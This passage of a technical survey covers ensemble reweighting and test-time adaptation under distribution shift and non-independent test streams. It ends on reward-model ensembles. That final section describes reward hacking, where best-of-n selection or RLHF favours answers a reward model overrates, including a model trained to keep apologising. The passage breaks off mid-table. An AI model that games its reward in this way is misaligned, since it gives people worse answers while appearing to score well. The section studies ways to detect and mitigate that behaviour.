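The HyRe paper states that the method maintains or slightly improves accuracy on the dataset the labels did not come from, but harmlessness labels lower accuracy on helpfulness by 2.1 points. On a test set split equally between the two, those labels would still raise accuracy by about 2.3 points, because the gain on harmlessness is larger than the loss on helpfulness.

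The other experiment mixed labels from two RewardBench datasets, one of maths solutions and one of harmless requests that a chatbot should not refuse. With no maths labels, accuracy on maths was 72.6%. When a tenth of the labels were about maths, it rose to 98.9%, while accuracy on the requests fell from 88.3% to 86.6%. So a few labels from a neglected part of the target can greatly improve accuracy on that part. The experiment had no equal-we ​ight baseline, so it doesn't show whether labels from only one dataset are worse than no labels.

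Suppose the test examples are split evenly between two clusters. Head A has an error rate of 10% on cluster 1 and 40% on cluster 2, and head B has an error rate of 20% on each. On the whole test set, A's error rate is 25% and B's is 20%, so B is better.

On 20 random labelled examples from cluster 1, A makes two mistakes on average and B makes four. Those counts give A a weight of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. With ten examples from each cluster, A makes five mistakes on average and B makes four, which gives B a weight of 0.73.

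If the heads give definite answers, the ensemble follows the heavier head whenever they disagree. Equal weights, with a coin toss to settle disagreements, would give an error rate of 22.5%. Compared with that, HyRe lowers the error rate by 2.5 points when the labels are evenly spread and raises it by 2.5 points when they come from cluster 1. A researcher who took both the labels and the test data from cluster 1 would measure an improvement of five points.

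More labels from the same cluster make the problem worse. With 100 from cluster 1, the expected difference is ten mistakes, which gives A a weight above 0.9999. Real error counts vary, so even with 20 evenly spread labels, roughly a quarter of samples would favour A. Real ensembles have more heads, which weakens the effect. After 20 labels on RewardBench, the weights were on average about as spread out as equal weights on 43 of the 100 heads.

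Dividing each $L_k$ by a number $\tau$ greater than 1 makes the weights less extreme. If 20 labels contain only as much information as 10 independent ones, $\tau = 2$ corrects for that. The loss in accuracy seems small. On ten RewardBench datasets with 20 labels each, accuracy was 93.7% with $\tau = 1$ and 93.5% with $\tau = 2$, compared with 92.4% for equal weights. But dividing by $\tau$ only addresses dependence. In the example, A would still get a weight of 0.73 from cluster 1's labels.

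Drift causes a similar problem, because old losses keep their full weight in $L_k$. Suppose head A made ten fewer mistakes than head B under last month's content-moderation rules, but B's error rate is ten percentage points lower than A's under the new rules. The two heads will have equal weights again only after about 100 new labels. Lee and colleagues suggest content moderation with changing norms as a use for HyRe, but they also say it does not handle a continuous stream of examples.

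### Choosing labels by disagreement

Choosing to label examples where the heads disagree saves effort, as it does for DivDis, but it also changes what an error count means. In the example, if the labels are binary and the heads' errors are independent within each cluster, the heads disagree on 26% of cluster 1 and 44% of cluster 2.

| Where the 20 labels come from | Expected errors, A | Expected errors, B | Weight of A |
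|---|---|---|---|
| Both clusters, all examples | 5 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Both clusters, disagreements only | 11.4 | 8.6 | 0.05 |
| Cluster 1, all examples | 2 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Cluster 1, disagreements only | 6.2 | 13.8 | 0.9995 |

A random sample of all disagreements still favours the right head, but with more confidence than 20 labels justify. HyRe instead takes the examples with the highest disagreement scores, and if those are all in cluster 1, it puts almost all the weight on the wrong head.

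Choosing which examples to label made little difference on RewardBench. With 40 labels per dataset, two selection rules scored 89.8% and 89.0%, compared with 88.8% for random selection. With one label, both rules scored about a point lower than random selection and slightly lower than equal weights.

Importance weights can correct the bias if the selection is random with known probabilities. If a rule draws example $i$ from a pool of $N$ with probability $q_i$, that example's loss should have weight $1/(Nq_i)$. If a rule takes 15 labels from cluster 1 and five from cluster 2, although the clusters are equally large, weights of 2/3 and 2 restore the expected losses of 5 for A and 4 for B. The weighted estimates are somewhat less precise, since the effective sample size falls from 20 to 15.

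Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive weights for labels chosen one at a time without replacement. The $m$-th of $M$ labels gets the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the rule chose it from the examples still unlabelled. If every choice is uniformly random, all the weights are 1.

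This correction can't be used with HyRe's current selection rule, which always takes the example with the highest score and so gives every other example a selection probability of zero. Drawing examples at random, with higher probabilities where the heads disagree more, would fix that. No weights can help if the whole pool comes from a single cluster.

### A test with labels from one slide

Lee and colleagues do not report a test in which all the labels come from one cluster or period of the target. Camelyon17 would suit such a test, because HyRe has a gain there that it could lose:

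1. Train the heads once. Set aside five of the test hospital's ten slides for labels and use the other five for scoring.
2. Draw 30 labels at random in two ways, either six from each of the five label slides or all 30 from one of them. Half should show tumour in both cases, so that the class proportions don't change as well.
3. Compute HyRe's gain over equal weights on the same test patches for both sets of labels.
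4. Repeat this with each label slide in turn, with new random labels and with other divisions of the ten slides.

The result is the difference between the two gains. Scoring the ensemble on the remaining patches of the labelled slide would help explain this difference. A large gain there and none on the test slides would mean that the weights fit that slide rather than the hospital as a whole. For timestamped data, the same test would compare the gain from labels in the first week with the gain from labels spread over the whole test period.

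### LADDER: weights from unlabelled inputs

LADDER sets its weights without target labels. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a separate classifier for each source domain, such as a year or a camera location. They also train a network to summarise each image's "style", meaning features that reveal which domain it comes from.

LADDER compares the styles of a new target's unlabelled images with those of each source domain's images. The distance $d_e$ to domain $e$ is roughly the average distance the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. The $K$ nearest domains get weights proportional to $\exp(-d_e/\tau)$, and the rest get zero. This is HyRe's formula with distances in place of error counts.

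The method assumes that domains with similar styles have similar relations between content and label, so it can handle a concept shift that comes with a visible change. But if physicians adopt a looser criterion for labelling the same X-rays, the styles stay the same, so the weights do too. The theory also assumes that the images in each domain are i.i.d.

| Method | FMoW, accuracy | iWildCam, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
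|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| Source classifiers, equal weights | 49.7 | 44.4 | 4.5 |
| Nearest source classifier only | 49.1 | 58.0 | 11.6 |
| LADDER | 50.2 | 61.7 | 11.6 |

On FMoW, most of the gain over ERM comes from the separate classifiers, and the weights add only half a point. The weights add 17 points on iWildCam, where LADDER sets them separately for each test camera, so its target is one location rather than a mixture of 48. However, the iWildCam baseline is weak. Koh and colleagues reported 71.6% accuracy and a macro F1 of 31.0 for ERM, well above every score in the table. Jiang and colleagues trained on only 64 camera locations and used a different loss, which may explain part of the difference.

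In both experiments, LADDER sets its weights using images from the same test set or camera as the images it then classifies, so the adaptation sample matches the test data by construction. In deployment, LADDER would have to classify a camera's new photographs using weights based on earlier ones.

A simulation varied the size of the target sample. With one example, LADDER did about as well as equal weights. With 1,000, it reached 73.0% on one target and 85.8% on another, compared with 49.6% and 38.7% for equal weights. These samples were random draws from the target, so the simulation shows how many independent examples LADDER needs. It does not show how well LADDER works with correlated examples, such as ten photographs from one burst.

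### Robust Satisficing Ensemble: weights fixed in advance

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, use no target data at all. Their method, RSE, combines eight language models with weights learned from labelled source data, and it tries to limit how quickly the ensemble gets worse as the class proportions change. Write $R(w,q)$ for the expected squared error of an ensemble with weights $w$ when the class proportions are $q$, and $p$ for the source proportions. The user chooses an acceptable error $\tau$. The ensemble's "fragility" is the smallest $\kappa \ge 0$ for which

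$$R(w,q) \le \tau + \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) \quad \text{for all } q,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $q$ is from $p$. RSE looks for the weights with the lowest fragility. It alternates between finding the most harmful class proportions for the current weights, which are proportional to $p_j\exp(r_j/\kappa)$ for a class with error $r_j$, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error under those proportions.

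The guarantee requires pure label shift, since each $r_j$ must stay the same. Under that assumption, it also covers class proportions that drift during the test, much like the bound for Group DRO. RSE uses no adaptation sample, so it avoids the risk of an unrepresentative one.

Cetinkaya and colleagues tested it by drawing a growing share of the test data from the class that is hardest for the models. The table shows accuracy on SST-5, a dataset of film reviews labelled for sentiment on a five-point scale. ERM here means choosing the ensemble weights that minimise average loss on the source data.

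| Share moved to the hardest class | ERM | RSE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.9 | 48.0 | −4.9 |
| 0.31 | 45.3 | 44.2 | −1.1 |
| 0.45 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.73 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 28.3 | 36.3 | 8.0 |

This sweep is a useful stress test because it shows where the gain changes sign. The average over the sweep is less informative because it depends on how the levels are spaced. RSE's lead over ERM averages 3.4 points across the 11 levels, but eight of those levels move more than half of the data. If the levels were evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the average lead would be about 1.4 points.

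The sweep also covers only shifts towards the kind of target RSE is designed for. Since RSE already scores below ERM with no shift, the gap would probably widen if the easiest class became more common. One of the eight models, used alone, averaged 39.9% on SST-5, compared with 40.3% for RSE, so much of RSE's robustness there may come from relying on the most stable model. But on TREC, a set of questions to classify by type, RSE beat the best single model by 2.8 points.

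Two other tests used shifts that are not pure label shift. On news headlines from later years, RSE scored 78.8% and ERM 78.1%. On CivilComments, RSE's worst-group accuracy was 59.7% and ERM's was 56.8%. Cetinkaya and colleagues chose $\tau$ separately for each dataset but kept the other methods' settings fixed, which may account for some of these smaller gains.

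## Test-time adaptation when examples arrive in order

Test-time adaptation updates a model on the test examples while it is being tested on them, so each example can affect the predictions on every later one. The model's average score can therefore depend on the order of the examples. Researchers can measure how much a method relies on independent examples by changing only their order.

### Batch normalisation and Tent

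Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature before passing it on. For a feature value $f$, the layer computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{f - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the feature's mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Normally $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the training data. The simplest kind of test-time adaptation, test-time normalisation, uses the mean and variance of the current test batch instead. If a new camera raises a feature by the same amount in every image, subtracting the batch mean removes the change.

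Tent (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$. After each batch, it takes a gradient step to lower the entropy of the model's predictions, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. A 60%/40% prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and a 90%/10% prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so lowering entropy makes the model more confident. Tent needs no labels, but it reinforces wrong predictions as well as right ones.

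### A batch with only one class

Suppose a model uses a single feature that averages +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and predicts A when the feature is positive. A batch with equal numbers of both classes has a mean of 0, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. A batch that contains only class A has a mean of +1. When the layer subtracts this mean, it removes the class signal as if it were an effect of the camera. The batch is then centred on 0, so the model assigns half of the images to class B.

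To see how this affects a method's gain, suppose that the values in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 and that a new camera adds 1 to every value. Both classes are equally common in the stream as a whole. With large batches, the error rates are:

| Composition of each batch | No adaptation | Batch mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Half from each class | 25% | 2% |
| 80% from one class | 25% | 17% |
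| All from one class | 25% | 50% |

All three rows can come from the same images, shown in different orders. Adaptation raises accuracy by 23 points with the first ordering and lowers it by 25 points with the last.

### Reordering the test set

The standard stress test is to rearrange a shuffled test set so that images of the same class bunch together. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, do it as follows:

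1. Divide the stream into segments.
2. For each class, draw a set of proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, one proportion per segment.
3. Spread the images of that class over the segments in these proportions.
4. Join the segments into one stream.

A parameter $\delta$ controls how strongly the classes bunch. With ten segments and a parameter of 0.1 for each, two images of the same class fall in the same segment 55% of the time. With a parameter of 10, this drops to 11%, close to the 10% expected from a full shuffle. RLSbench used the same distribution to change the target's class proportions, but reordering keeps the overall proportions the same. Unlike a time-ordered split, it also doesn't change which examples are in the test set.

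Gong and colleagues used $\delta = 0.1$ for CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test images. ImageNet-C does the same with ImageNet, but it has too few images per class for this procedure, so they sorted it by class. The table shows error rates with batches of 64. CoTTA, designed for target distributions that keep changing, averages predictions over altered copies of each image. NOTE is Gong and colleagues' own method.

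| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, ordered | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3 | 42.3 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Test-time normalisation | 21.6 | 73.4 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 75.5 | 71.5 | 97.0 |
| LAME | 44.1 | 36.2 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 70.3 | 80.6 |

On CIFAR-10-C, Tent beats the unadapted model by 23.5 points when test examples are shuffled but falls 34.1 points below it when they arrive in order. Test-time normalisation alone does almost as badly, so most of the drop comes from recentring the batch rather than from minimising entropy. Larger batches help because they are more likely to contain several classes, but users then have to wait longer for predictions and the model adapts more slowly.

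LAME (Boudiaf et al., 2022) adjusts only the network's output probabilities, based on the similarity between images in a batch. It does better than no adaptation on the ordered stream, probably because similar images in a batch usually share a class there, but slightly worse on shuffled data. Assuming that examples are independent, and so testing only on shuffled data, can therefore also hide a method's benefits.

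Gong and colleagues also tested streams that were already in order. KITTI consists of frames recorded from a moving car, and they added artificial rain to the frames. HARTH contains accelerometer recordings of people's activities, with the sensor on the back in the source data and on the thigh in the target data. Tent raised the error rate from 12.3% to 39.6% on KITTI and from 62.6% to 64.1% on HARTH. NOTE lowered it to 10.9% on KITTI and 51.0% on HARTH, although the improvement on KITTI is smaller than the variation between training runs. Moving a sensor to another part of the body is a difficult shift in any order, so running the same methods on shuffled recordings would show how much of Tent's failure is due to the order.

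### Balanced memory and instance-aware normalisation

NOTE combines two repairs. The first is a memory that holds 64 past test images, and the model adapts to the memory instead of the current batch. For each new image, the procedure works like this:

1. Predict the image's class. If the memory has space, store the image.
2. If the memory is full and the predicted class isn't among its most common classes, replace a random image from one of those classes.
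3. Otherwise, replace a random stored image of the same predicted class with probability $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of images of that class in the memory and $n$ is the number seen so far.

The third step gives old and new images of a class a similar chance of being in the memory. The balance relies on predicted labels, so a model that confuses two classes will also fill its memory with the wrong mixture of classes.

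The second repair, instance-aware normalisation, stops the layer from using other images in the batch. It compares the training mean $\bar\mu$ with the feature's mean over all positions in a single image. If the two differ by no more than four standard errors, the layer uses $\bar\mu$; otherwise, it shifts $\bar\mu$ towards the image mean by the excess. For example, with a training mean of 0, a standard error of 0.1 and an image mean of 0.7, it would subtract 0.3.

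Gong and colleagues tested the two repairs separately on CIFAR-10-C:

| Version | Error, shuffled | Error, ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| Balanced memory only | 25.8 | 27.5 |
| Instance-aware normalisation only | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| Both (NOTE) | 20.1 | 21.1 |
| Instance-aware normalisation with a plain random memory | 20.7 | 20.5 |

Instance-aware normalisation alone provides 17.7 of NOTE's 21.2-point gain on the ordered stream. That version never learns from the stream, so the order can't affect it. However, the source model must be trained or fine-tuned with the new layers, so it differs from the unadapted baseline. The third row would be a fairer baseline for NOTE's adaptation, which gains 3.5 points over it on the ordered stream and 4.5 on the shuffled one. Balancing the memory by class seems to matter little on this dataset, since a random sample of past images does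 about as well. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, balancing lowers the error on the ordered stream from 48.2% to 47.0%.

The repairs can reduce accuracy when the data are shuffled. On shuffled CIFAR-10-C, NOTE's error is 1.3 points higher than Tent's. When Gong and colleagues assumed an i.i.d. stream, dropped the memory and used a learning rate ten times as high, NOTE's error fell from 20.1% to 17.6%. On ImageNet-C, however, the version with the memory was better by 1.4 points.

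NOTE keeps about 95% of its gain over the unadapted model when CIFAR-10-C is reordered, but only 35% when ImageNet-C is reordered. The stronger bunching in ImageNet-C could explain the difference, because a memory of 64 images can cover at most 64 of the 1,000 classes.

### Video tracks instead of artificial order

Dirichlet reordering makes the labels dependent, but the images are still separate photographs. In a video, consecutive images also show the same object from nearly the same angle. *ADVMEM* adds this second kind of dependence in a simple experiment that duplicates images within each batch of a class-bunched CIFAR-10-C to imitate a video clip. Tent's error rises from 75.3% to 85.1%. The error of RoTTA, a 2023 method by Yuan, Xie and Li, rises the most, from 27.6% to 66.8%. Without adaptation, the error is 44.1%.

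RoTTA was designed for ordered streams. It keeps a memory that balances the predicted classes and discards old or uncertain images first. Duplicates can still fill each class's share of the memory, so a method can pass the usual stress test but fail when images repeat.

The paper's main contribution to evaluation is a benchmark called Inherent Temporal Dependencies (ITD). It has over 220,000 images of about 23,000 objects in 21 classes, cropped from every fifth frame of YouTube videos. The images of one object form a track. The benchmark applies the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C and arranges the images in three ways:

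| Method | One frame per track, shuffled | Whole tracks, random order | Whole tracks, bunched by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 46.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| SHOT-IM | 39.3 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| RoTTA | 53.4 | 51.3 | 79.3 |

These are error rates, and random guessing among 21 classes would give about 95%. SHOT-IM, the best method on shuffled frames, fails completely on tracks. It trains the model to make confident predictions spread across the classes, which is reasonable for a varied batch but wrong when every frame in the batch shows the same dog.

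RoTTA is the only one of the three methods that works on whole tracks in random order. On shuffled frames, its error is 6.6 points higher than Tent's and 14.1 points higher than SHOT-IM's. When tracks of the same class also bunch together, RoTTA's error rises to 79.3%. That is probably worse than the unadapted model, which has an error of 62.4% on shuffled frames. The comparison is inexact because the shuffled test uses one frame from each track, while the other two tests use every frame. Reporting the unadapted model's error on whole tracks would show the gain from adaptation directly.

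*ADVMEM* attributes RoTTA's failure to a memory that starts empty and contains no examples of classes that appear late in the stream. It proposes filling the memory in advance with artificial images, each made by altering random noise until the network assigns it to a randomly chosen class. This helps most when tracks arrive in random order, so that objects repeat but classes don't bunch. In that setting, adding both a memory and these images reduces SHOT-IM's error from 94.7% to 48.9%. With tracks bunched by class, SHOT-IM's error is still 91.7%, and RoTTA's falls only from 79.3% to 75.5%.

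*GoTTA be Diverse*, a later comparison of memory policies, separates the choice of memory from the choice of adaptation method by pairing existing methods, including Tent and RoTTA, with several rules for which images to keep. Some rules ignore the model's predictions, for example by keeping only the most recent images. Others balance the predicted classes, and a third group also tries to keep the images within each class varied. The paper reports that diversity within classes helps most when the memory is small and the stream is not i.i.d. With room for 32 images and ten classes, a balanced memory holds about three images per class, and without a check for similarity, all three could be frames of the same car.

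A weakness of the proposed check is that it compares the model's predicted probabilities rather than the images. One version rejects a new image if its probabilities are within a distance of 0.005 of those of a stored image. Two very different cars that the model recognises with 99.9% and 99.7% confidence could therefore count as duplicates, and two frames of the same car could count as different if the model is unsure about one of them. Comparing features from earlier layers of the network might detect near-copies better.

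### When and where to reset

Even without bunching, errors can build up over a long stream until the model assigns nearly every image to a few classes, a failure called model collapse. In 2023, Press and colleagues proposed RDumb, a simple solution that restores the model's original parameters every 1,000 batches.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, found that about 40% of these resets lowered accuracy. Across the ten batches after such a reset, accuracy was on average 11.6 points lower than across the ten before it, and the model took an average of 214 batches to recover. Their alternative, ASR, watches how concentrated the predictions are on a few classes:

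1. Average the model's raw class scores over the batch and convert them into probabilities $\hat p_c$.
2. Calculate the concentration $\sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c$, which is higher when fewer classes dominate.
3. If it exceeds its own running average, reset the layers closest to the output. At least half of the layers are always included, and more if the excess is larger.

ASR also pulls important parameters back towards their values before the reset, so the model loses less of what it has learned.

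The next table shows accuracies for ROID, an adaptation method that keeps mixing the original parameters into the current ones, and for ETA, a version of Tent that skips unreliable and repetitive images. CCC is a benchmark of streams of about 7.5 million images each, in which one corruption fades out as another fades in. The last two columns use a shorter stream that goes through all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions one after another.

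| Method | CCC, easy | CCC, hard | 15 corruptions, shuffled | 15 corruptions, bunched by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 1.3 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 0.3 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 12.5 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| ROID with RDumb | 49.7 | 15.4 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 22.2 | 49.5 | 49.1 |

Fixed resets lowered ROID's accuracy by 0.6 points on the shuffled stream, where resets were unnecessary. ASR avoids this loss, but it takes 0.200 seconds per batch, compared with 0.125 for ROID.

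Bunching by class hardly changes any of these scores, even though Lim and colleagues used the same Dirichlet parameter, 0.1, that raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C by 58 points. This may be because there are 1,000 classes, so a segment can contain many of them even if each class appears in only a few segments. The parameter alone therefore doesn't describe how severe a test is. The average number of classes per batch would be easier to compare between datasets.

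Lim and colleagues also changed the timing of the drift. In the original CCC, each corruption lasts for a fixed time, which suits a method with fixed resets. In their version, each lasts for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches at random. On one ordering of the hard level, the results were:

| Timing | ROID | With RDumb | With ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 9.6 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| Random | 16.5 | 16.0 | 21.6 |

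With random timing, RDumb's gain over ROID falls from 4.4 points to −0.5, even though RDumb's accuracy rises, because ROID does much better. ASR's gain also falls, from 11.6 to 5.1 points, while its accuracy hardly changes. The accuracy of the two reset methods alone would not show either drop.

A model whose predictions are concentrated in a few classes may not have collapsed, because the batch may really contain only a few classes. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always possible to tell these cases apart without labels. They argue that a reset is useful either way, since a one-sided batch also pushes the model in a bad direction. In one experiment, accuracy improved when they lowered the threshold, even though this caused more unnecessary resets.

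### Choosing the settings

The results also depend on settings such as the learning rate and the time between resets. Each update changes the model that will process the next batch, so one can't judge a setting from a few separate batches. A deployed system also has no target labels for comparing settings. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2023), which introduced the TTAB benchmark, is the usual reference on this problem. *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) cites it among the evidence that realistic ways of choosing a model can change or even reverse the benefit of adaptation.

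Lim and colleagues compared several formulas for how quickly ASR's running average should change, and found that the choice greatly affected accuracy on the hard level of CCC. One formula had an accuracy of 51.5% on the easy level but 0.3% on the hard level, while the one they chose had 51.2% and 21.4%. Someone who tuned the method on the easy level would have picked the formula that fails on the hard level. They avoided this by tuning on 5% of one hard stream and then using the same settings on every dataset. However, this required a labelled stream at least as difficult as those the method would be used on later.

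A method's best settings can also depend on the order of the data, as with NOTE's higher learning rate. Comparisons should therefore state whether each method's settings were tuned on shuffled or ordered streams. *ADVMEM* reports an extensive search for each method's best settings, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain Tent's 94% error on tracks.

### When unlabelled evidence can't identify the best action

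Could a system look at the unlabelled data and decide whether to adapt at all? Jhawar and Wang study this question with a one-feature model much like the earlier example:

$$X = \delta + \mu Y + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $\delta$ is now the size of the shift, such as the amount a new camera adds. The system can either leave the decision threshold at 0 (KEEP) or move it to the mean of $n$ unlabelled target examples (RECENTER). It then classifies a new example.

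With KEEP, the error rate is

$$R_K(\delta) = 1 - \frac{\Phi\bigl((\mu + \delta)/\sigma\bigr) + \Phi\bigl((\mu - \delta)/\sigma\bigr)}{2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It rises with the size of the shift. With RECENTER, the error rate doesn't depend on the shift, but it includes noise from estimating the mean. Near the best threshold, the extra error is proportional to the squared distance from it. That squared distance is $\delta^2$ for KEEP and on average $(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)/n$ for RECENTER. The two options are therefore equally good at a critical shift of approximately

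$$\delta_c(n) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

KEEP is better for smaller shifts and RECENTER for larger ones. Jhawar and Wang prove that, for every $n$, the better method changes at exactly one shift size. That size is about 0.14 for 64 examples and the earlier values, $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$.

This formula assumes independent examples. If the labels within a batch had even a mild correlation of 0.05, the design effect would multiply the labels' contribution to the variance, $\mu^2/n$, by about 4. The critical shift, at which adaptation starts to help, would nearly double to roughly 0.26.

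The target mean isn't enough to choose between the options. A mean of 0.4 could come from a camera that adds 0.4 to every value, or from a target in which 70% of examples belong to class A. With a very large adaptation sample, the error rates would be:

| Reason for the mean of 0.4 | KEEP | RECENTER |
|---|---|---|
| The camera adds 0.4 | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| 70% of examples are from class A | 2.3% | 8.1% |

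When class A is more common, the best threshold moves down because a borderline example is more likely to be an A, but RECENTER moves its threshold up. A histogram of the values would distinguish the two cases, since its peaks are at 1.4 and −0.6 in the first case and at 1 and −1 in the second.

More generally, suppose two equally likely situations produce evidence with the same distribution but have different best actions. Any rule that relies only on this evidence will choose wrongly at least half the time on average. If the distributions differ, the lower bound on the error rate is $(1 - \mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV is their total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A more sophisticated rule or more training data can't bring the error rate below this bound.

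The evidence may leave out the order in which examples arrive. Jhawar and Wang tested whether order changes the best choice among five actions: no adaptation, test-time normalisation, Tent, ROID and another method, DeYO. They created pairs of streams with the same images, one shuffled and one bunched. On CIFAR-100-C, the best action differed between the two streams in 157 of 270 pairs, and they class 82 of these reversals as strong. On DomainNet-126, a set of photographs, paintings and sketches, it differed in 33 of 36 pairs, with 27 strong reversals.

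Any summary that ignores order is the same for both streams in a pair, so a rule based on it must choose the same action for both. Jhawar and Wang compared such rules with ones that also use how the unadapted model's outputs change along the stream. The table shows how many percentage points each rule's error rate was above that of the best action:

| Rule | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|
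| Never adapt | 4.98 | 1.93 |
| Evidence that ignores order | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| Evidence that includes order | 0.31 | 0.03 |

On DomainNet-126, eleven numbers describing how the unadapted model's confidence and predicted classes vary from one group of 32 images to the next were enough to get the result in the last row. The unadapted model's predictions can't collapse during the stream, so a long run of one predicted class is better evidence that the images are bunched by class than ASR's measure of concentration is.

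The DomainNet-126 problem was also easy. No adaptation was best on all 36 bunched streams, and ROID was best on most of the shuffled ones, so a rule only had to detect bunching. Jhawar and Wang designed both experiments so that order would matter. When they varied the CIFAR-100-C streams at random instead, using order no longer helped. The rule that used it had an error 0.34 points above that of the best action, compared with 0.21 for a competing rule that ignored order.

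## Reward-model ensembles when the tested answers are selected by the model

In the cases so far, the test examples existed before the method saw them. When a language model uses a reward model to choose its answers, the reward model helps determine which examples it is tested on. Choosing high-scoring answers also favours answers that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The language model trained against it kept apologising until training collapsed.

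### How a reward model learns

Write $r(x,y)$ for the score that a reward model gives to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers usually train it on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}},$$

so a difference of 1 between the scores means a 73% chance. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Held-out accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score.

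Developers mainly use a reward model in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the language model to score highly, usually with the PPO algorithm. The training objective is the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the model has moved. A smaller $\lambda$ allows stronger optimisation.

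### Why held-out accuracy doesn't cover selected answers

Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score lower than a given answer. Best-of-$n$ returns an answer at position $u$ with $n u^{n-1}$ times its original probability. Among the returned answers, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so the divergence from the starting model is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log(n u^{n-1})\bigr] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

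For $n = 64$, the formula gives about 3.2 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). It is an upper bound when answers can repeat. For example, a model that always writes the same answer has a divergence of zero for any $n$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a more precise estimate.

At $n = 64$, 47% of the returned answers come from the top 1% of scores. Held-out pairs contain few such answers, so they provide little evidence of how well the reward model scores such high-scoring answers. The pairs also often come from a different language model, which adds a second distribution shift.

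Selection causes covariate shift, since it changes how often each answer appears but not the answer's quality. One could therefore weight random answers of known quality by $n u^{n-1}$. This would reduce the effective sample size to a fraction $(2n-1)/n^2$ of the original, so 1,000 answers would be equivalent to about 31 at $n = 64$. At $n = 12{,}500$, nearly all the weight would fall on a single answer.

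### A rare error in a long search

Suppose a reward model gives 99% of answers a score equal to their true quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1% are worthless, but the model gives them a score of 2. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so held-out accuracy is at least 98%.

| $n$ | Divergence (nats) | Average score | Worthless answers returned | Average true quality |
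|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.10 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.47 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 1.92 | 92% | 0.08 |

As $n$ increases, the score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at about $n = 9$ and then falls, so the scores alone would not show where to stop. This pattern is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which best-of-$n$ must eventually reduce true quality, and proposes tuning the strength of selection to avoid this.

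### What an ensemble can fix

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the scores of $k$ reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda_v\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

The third rule penalises disagreement, with a weight $\lambda_v$. The next table applies the rules to a worthless answer, with $\lambda_v = 0.5$. Good answers score at most 1, as before.

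| Scores from five members | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 |
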